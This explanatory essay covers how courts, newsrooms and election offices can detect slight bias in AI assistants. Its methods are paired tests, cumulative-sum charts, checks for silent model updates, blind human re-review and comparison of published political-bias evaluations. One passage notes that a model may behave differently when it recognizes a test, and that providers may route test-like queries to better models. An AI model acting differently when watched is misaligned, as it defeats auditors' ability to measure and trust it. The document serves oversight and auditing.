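Suppose 6% of pairs favor one side, 4% favor the other and the rest come out the same. Then *d* is 10%, *s* is 2 points, and the test needs about 1,960 pairs.

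| Shift to detect | Two separate groups | Paired test, if 10% of pairs differ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points (50% to 55%) | 1,560 cases in each | 310 pairs |
| 3 points (50% to 53%) | 4,350 cases in each | 870 pairs |
| 2 points (50% to 52%) | 9,800 cases in each | 1,960 pairs |

If a model answers the same question differently from one attempt to the next, *d* rises whether or not the model is biased. Testers can reduce this noise by asking each version several times and taking the most common answer.

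### Adding up weekly results

Few institutions can run 1,960 pairs at once, but they can collect them gradually. With 200 pairs a week and the same 2-point shift, about 12 pairs would favor one side and 8 the other. Chance typically moves the difference by about 4.5 (√20), so a difference of 4 is about 0.9 standard errors. A tester who judged each week separately would detect the shift in about one week out of seven. After ten weeks, the counts would be about 120 and 80. That difference is 2.8 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce.

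Checking the total every week creates a new problem, because each check is another opportunity for a false alarm. Ten checks at the 5% level raise the overall chance of one to about 19%. The cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page described in 1954, allows for continuous checking. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mention it as an option for monitoring AI models. In this example, the tester would keep a running total for each direction:

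1. Each week, count the pairs that favor side A and subtract those that favor side B.
2. Subtract another 2, which is half the weekly difference that a 2-point shift would produce, and add the result to the total.
3. If the total is below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm if the total reaches 22.

Without a bias, the total keeps falling back to zero. With a 2-point shift toward side A, it rises by about 2 a week and reaches 22 after about 11 weeks on average. By a standard approximation, an unbiased system would cause a false alarm in either direction about once every five years.

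That rate is tolerable for one topic, but a newsroom that watched 50 topics would get nine or ten false alarms a year. Each would take time to investigate, and staff who kept finding nothing might start to ignore the alarms. Raising the threshold from 22 to 33 would cut the false alarms to about one a year across all 50 topics, but the chart would then take about 17 weeks to detect the same shift. Similarly, a one-time test of 50 topics would need about 4,270 pairs per topic, instead of 1,960, to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

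Comparing each week's results only with the previous week's can miss a bias that grows slowly. A lean that grows by 0.1 points a week would never stand out from one week to the next, but after a year it would exceed 5 points. Testers should compare each week's results with the original ones as a fixed baseline. They should also draw new questions each week from the same large pool, because repeating the same 200 questions measures the lean on those more precisely but gives little information about the lean on others.

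### Known answers and paired tests

A bias is easier to find in a system's outputs than in its users' opinions. Velez and colleagues ran seven weekly surveys, each with more than 2,300 people. None detected an effect on opinions from the chatbot's hidden instruction about basic income, but the arguments that the instruction produced were easy to count in the chatbot's answers.

The simplest check on outputs is to ask the system questions with known answers. This can expose outdated rules and misreported rulings, and it can expose omissions if the testers list in advance what a complete answer should contain. The testers also need to record which side each error helps.

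Such a set can detect only the problems it covers. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, to keep answers short. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of tests, and one of them showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after introducing it. The company missed the effect at first even though it knew what it had changed, and an outside tester looking for a slant of similar size would not know where to look.

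A fault that affects only some answers can escape tests. From August 5, 2025, software faults sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that this affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. The company's tests missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not easily tell their complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback, and it didn't correct the routing until September 4. Users complained because the answers were noticeably worse, and they would not have that reason to complain about slightly slanted ones.

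Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's later requests were likely to go there too. An auditor with one account could therefore have seen the fault repeatedly or not at all, so testing from several accounts is safer.

Paired tests don't require an agreed correct answer, but they miss the effect of any detail that the testers didn't think to vary, and the model's stated reasons may not reveal that effect either. The tests also take many queries, although Arcuschin and colleagues used about a third fewer by stopping early.

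A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. A dishonest provider could also send questions that look like tests to a better model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends test questions that a provider can't distinguish from ordinary ones.

### Fixed versions and unannounced changes

An institution can prevent some changes by fixing the model version. Many companies let software developers use an API to request a dated version instead of a general name that always leads to the latest one. A general name can hide large changes. According to Abraham and Bucknall's *Silent Updates* (2026), the name "deepseek-chat" led to ten documented releases over 19 months. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice without changing the API name it requested.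 Within two months, the ratio of harmful to helpful behavior in the model's long conversations had flipped.

Staying on one version of a model preserves whatever bias that version already has, and the provider will eventually retire it. The documents the model retrieves and any system prompt the provider adds can also still change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that organizations treat each update as new software and test it before adopting it. This works only if they can keep using the old version while they test.

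Researchers have also developed tests for unannounced changes. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. But OpenAI had labeled these versions as different, so the study measured the effect of a known update and did not have to detect a hidden one.

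Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's open Llama models with answers from the original models. Their test checks whether answers from the two sources differ from each other more than answers from the same source do. It flagged 11 of the services and cost less than $1 per service. Some services' answers differed from the original model's more than a different model's answers would have. An auditor can use the same method on a closed model by comparing its current answers with saved ones.

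Cheaper methods can run all the time. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services every hour and recorded the probabilities the models gave to possible next words. They found 37 suspected changes in a little over four months. Two of the providers they contacted replied, but both declined to give details. At GPT-4.1's price, checking one service every hour would cost about 14 cents a year, but only 23% of the services they tried returned these probabilities.

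In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a later method that needs only the text of the answer. They searched for inputs on which a model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words, so that even a tiny change in the model can change which word it produces. They monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A provider's public change log confirmed that, in one case, the company had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different model.

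These tests assume that the provider serves everyone the same model. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, considers a provider that secretly answers only 10% of requests with a cheaper model. Honest providers vary their settings too. When the researchers allowed for this, two older tests, including an adapted version of Gao and colleagues', never detected the substitution with 200 requests. The new test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 comparisons, but almost never in one where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model. Running the new test requires a full copy of the advertised model, so auditors can't use it on closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude.

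All these tests detect change in any direction. They will miss a bias that has stayed the same since the model's release. They will also miss a change in how a system's search tool ranks sources on one subject, because the system's answer to "x" will stay the same. Since the tests cost little, an institution can run them every hour and rerun its paired tests whenever they detect a change.

### Logs, second models and blind re-review

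Institutions should log each question and answer, with the date, the model version, the system prompt if they control it, and the documents the system retrieved. Logs don't detect bias by themselves, but once bias is suspected, investigators need them to find out when it began and which cases it affected. Logs contain confidential material, so institutions need rules on who can read them. Such rules can slow an investigation, as Anthropic's privacy controls did in 2025 by limiting which conversations its engineers could examine.

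Testers can also put the same questions to a second model from another developer. This is inexpensive, and disagreements between the models help testers choose which answers people should review first. But language models share many of their errors, so agreement is weak evidence that an answer is neutral.

The strongest check is blind re-review, in which people decide a random sample of past cases again without AI and without seeing the original decisions. If they disagree with the AI-assisted decisions equally often in each direction, the assistant has probably not added a bias. If most of the disagreements go the same way, something has shifted the decisions, but the cause might be the assistant or a habit of the staff. Comparing the result with a re-review of cases from before the assistant was introduced would help separate the two.

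Reviewers need to work from the original file and do their own research, because if they start from the AI system's summary, they will miss the documents it left out. Working this way is slow. In the Los Angeles audit of past judgments, Worledge and colleagues had three people independently review each case and took the majority view. Each reviewer spent an average of 14.1 minutes on a case, more than three times as long as court staff do. At that pace, one person would need about 460 hours to review 1,960 cases, and three would need almost 1,400 hours in total.

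American election officials already do something similar after many elections. They draw a random sample of paper ballots, read them by hand and compare the results with the machine count. In a risk-limiting audit, they keep sampling until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, or until they have counted every ballot by hand. If the ballots match the machine's records, a few hundred can be enough to confirm the winner of a race decided by 2 points. The audit works because a fault in the counting machine can't change what the voter marked on paper.

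Re-reviewing court cases takes larger samples than re-reviewing ballots because people disagree about cases much more. Even on the narrow legal requirements in the Los Angeles files, pairs of reviewers gave different answers up to 12% of the time. If the reviewers are unbiased, their disagreements have no consistent direction, but they still raise *d* in the formula and so the number of cases needed. Close cases also lack the correct reading that a ballot has, so reviewers can offer only another human judgment, with whatever biases people share.

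### Measuring political bias without an agreed reference

AI companies face the same problem when they measure their own models' political bias. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias". In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published different methods for measuring bias without an agreed definition.

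In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grading model, GPT-5 thinking, scored each answer from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
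- covering one side more than another
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI found little bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on charged ones, and charged liberal questions affected the answers most. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones. The company also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias.

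The last figure is less reassuring than it sounds because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of answers were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones. More importantly, the grader looked for signs of bias in individual answers, so thousands of slightly slanted answers could all receive good scores. To find such a bias, OpenAI would have to compare answers across many matched questions and report which side the answers favored.

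OpenAI also left web search out of the test, although search largely determines which sources a user sees. The company wrote the standard itself and used its own model as the grader. If the grader has the same lean as the model it grades, it may score a slanted answer as neutral. OpenAI wrote reference answers to check the grader against, but even those did not score zero for bias, so the company had no example of perfect neutrality.

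Anthropic used paired prompts, which present the same subject from left-leaning and right-leaning positions. The grader checks whether the model engages equally well with both positions, whether it acknowledges opposing views, and whether it refuses one side more often. Anthropic has reported such results for each of its models since February 2025. Requiring equal treatment is a choice, because on some questions the evidence favors one side.

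The choice of grader affected the results. Anthropic mainly used Claude to grade the answers, then had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite but did not do what the user had asked. Adding a second company's model as a grader is an improvement because it revealed a difference in standards that would not have shown up with a single grader.

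Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors instead used public opinion as the reference, asking people how slanted the models' answers seemed. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and that a small change to the prompt made many models seem more neutral to users. This method doesn't rely on a company's own definition. But users can rate only a slant they notice. The public can also be wrong about the facts, so a company that adjusted its model to these ratings might make it less accurate.

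Independent tests, such as those by the *Washington Post* and the Dutch data protection authority, have used other references. Readers can judge a model better if an auditor uses two or three such references and reports the results separately instead of combining them into a single score. If the model leans the same way by all of them, the finding does not depend on one definition of neutrality.

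### Who has to check

The European Union's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, and systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. A general chatbot that answers a question about polling places was probably not built to influence votes, so it may not count as high-risk. Newsroom research tools are not on the list.

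The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and to help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system. Organizations that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them and keep the logs for at least six months. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is partly caused by workplace conditions the provider doesn't control, such as how an organization manages its staff. They also expect the duty on automation bias to be hard to enforce, because proving that someone relied too much on a system often requires knowing what an unbiased decision would have been.

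The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. A court that buys a research tool now should therefore require the testing and logging it needs in the contract instead of assuming the Act already guarantees them.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess risks to elections and public debate, pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to some internal data. These duties cover AI summaries inside a large search engine because the summaries are part of the search service. They cover a separate chatbot only if the European Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine.

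In the United States, the main federal rules on AI bias apply to what the government buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Under guidance issued in December 2025, agencies must write these "unbiased AI" principles into their contracts. Fortune (2025) links Anthropic's publication of its neutrality test to the administration's campaign against what it calls "woke AI". The rules don't apply to federal courts, newsrooms or local election offices. They could encourage companies to test for bias more often, but also to adjust their models to the current government's idea of neutrality. Independent tests from before and after a model is changed would help show whether companies had made such adjustments.

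None of these rules specifies how small a bias a provider must be able to detect, so a provider could comply using a test that would miss a shift of 3 points.

### What outside auditors can't see

Outside auditors lack the system prompt, the search logs and other users' answers, and they often can't tell which model they are testing. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine AI companies. All nine offered labeled model versions and seven published safety measurements, but no company gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one in its published tests. None of the seven companies with a consumer chatbot disclosed which dated version its chatbot was running.

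Replicate, a company that runs other developers' models, already identifies each version by a code computed from its contents, so an auditor can later check that it hasn't changed. Abraham and Bucknall propose that companies also log and disclose changes to system prompts, search tools and filters. This would particularly help detect slight bias, because any of these changes can alter the answers while the model stays the same.

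Contracts are another barrier. Six of the nine companies restrict testing, either directly or through broad bans on using the service to build competing products. An auditor without a lawyer may not want to risk breaching these bans, even if they aren't aimed at academics or journalists. Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith and in the public interest. Their scores are based on one person's reading of public documents, checked by a colleague, so some judgments about contract wording are debatable.

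An institution that pays for a system can negotiate better terms for monitoring it than an outside auditor gets. The most useful would be permission to test the system and publish the results, notice before any change to the model or its instructions, access to the retrieved documents, and enough time with the old version to compare it with the new one.

### A minimum program

Model queries are cheap, so the main cost of monitoring is staff time. The estimates below assume that people read only the pairs whose results differ, at five minutes each, and that software scores the rest. They exclude the initial work of writing the questions, which several institutions could share.

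| Institution | Regular check | Staff time | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | 200 paired tests a week | About 90 hours a year | A 2-point lean in the tool's answers, in about 11 weeks |
| Court | Blind re-review of 500 decisions a year | About 140 hours a year | A 4-point lean in decisions, in a year |
| Newsroom | Repeat research without AI on five stories a month, and a monthly count of the outlets the tool cites | About 145 hours a year | Missing outlets and experts, but only a large lean |
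| Election office | 240 chatbot answers in each of 12 rounds before an election | About 95 hours per election | Wrong deadlines and rules, and whether they make voting seem harder |

For the court, one person would re-review each decision, and two more would review the roughly 10% where the first disagreed with the original. At 14.1 minutes per review, this would take about 140 hours. The Los Angeles court's staff spend about 2,000 hours a year on default judgments in debt cases, so the re-review would add about 7%. More complex cases would take much longer, so a court might have to review fewer of them and could then detect only a larger bias.

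Repeating the research for sixty stories a year, at two hours each, would probably reveal an expert or outlet that the tool never mentions, but sixty stories are too few to detect a slight bias statistically. If the repeat research found a difference favoring one side or the other in 30% of the stories, a single newsroom could detect only a net lean of about 20 percentage points or more. Ten newsrooms that pooled their results could detect one of about 6 points. They would have to agree on how to score the stories, but they wouldn't need to share unpublished material.

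The election office would ask six chatbots 20 questions in two languages, as ISD did for each state, and spend about two minutes checking each answer against the office's own rules. It could run most of the rounds in the last two months before the election, when voters ask the most questions and companies still have time to correct mistakes. An election office should probably not judge whether a chatbot describes a ballot measure fairly, because either campaign could accuse it of taking sides. A university could judge this instead, using about 2,000 paired tests per measure, and publish the questions after the vote.

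Each institution should decide in advance what it will do after an alarm. It could begin by running a fresh set of about 2,000 pairs, since some alarms will be false. If the lean is still there, staff should stop using the tool for that kind of question, send the results to the provider and review past work again. They can start with the decisions made after the last week in which the cumulative-sum chart's total was zero, since that week is a rough estimate of when the lean began.
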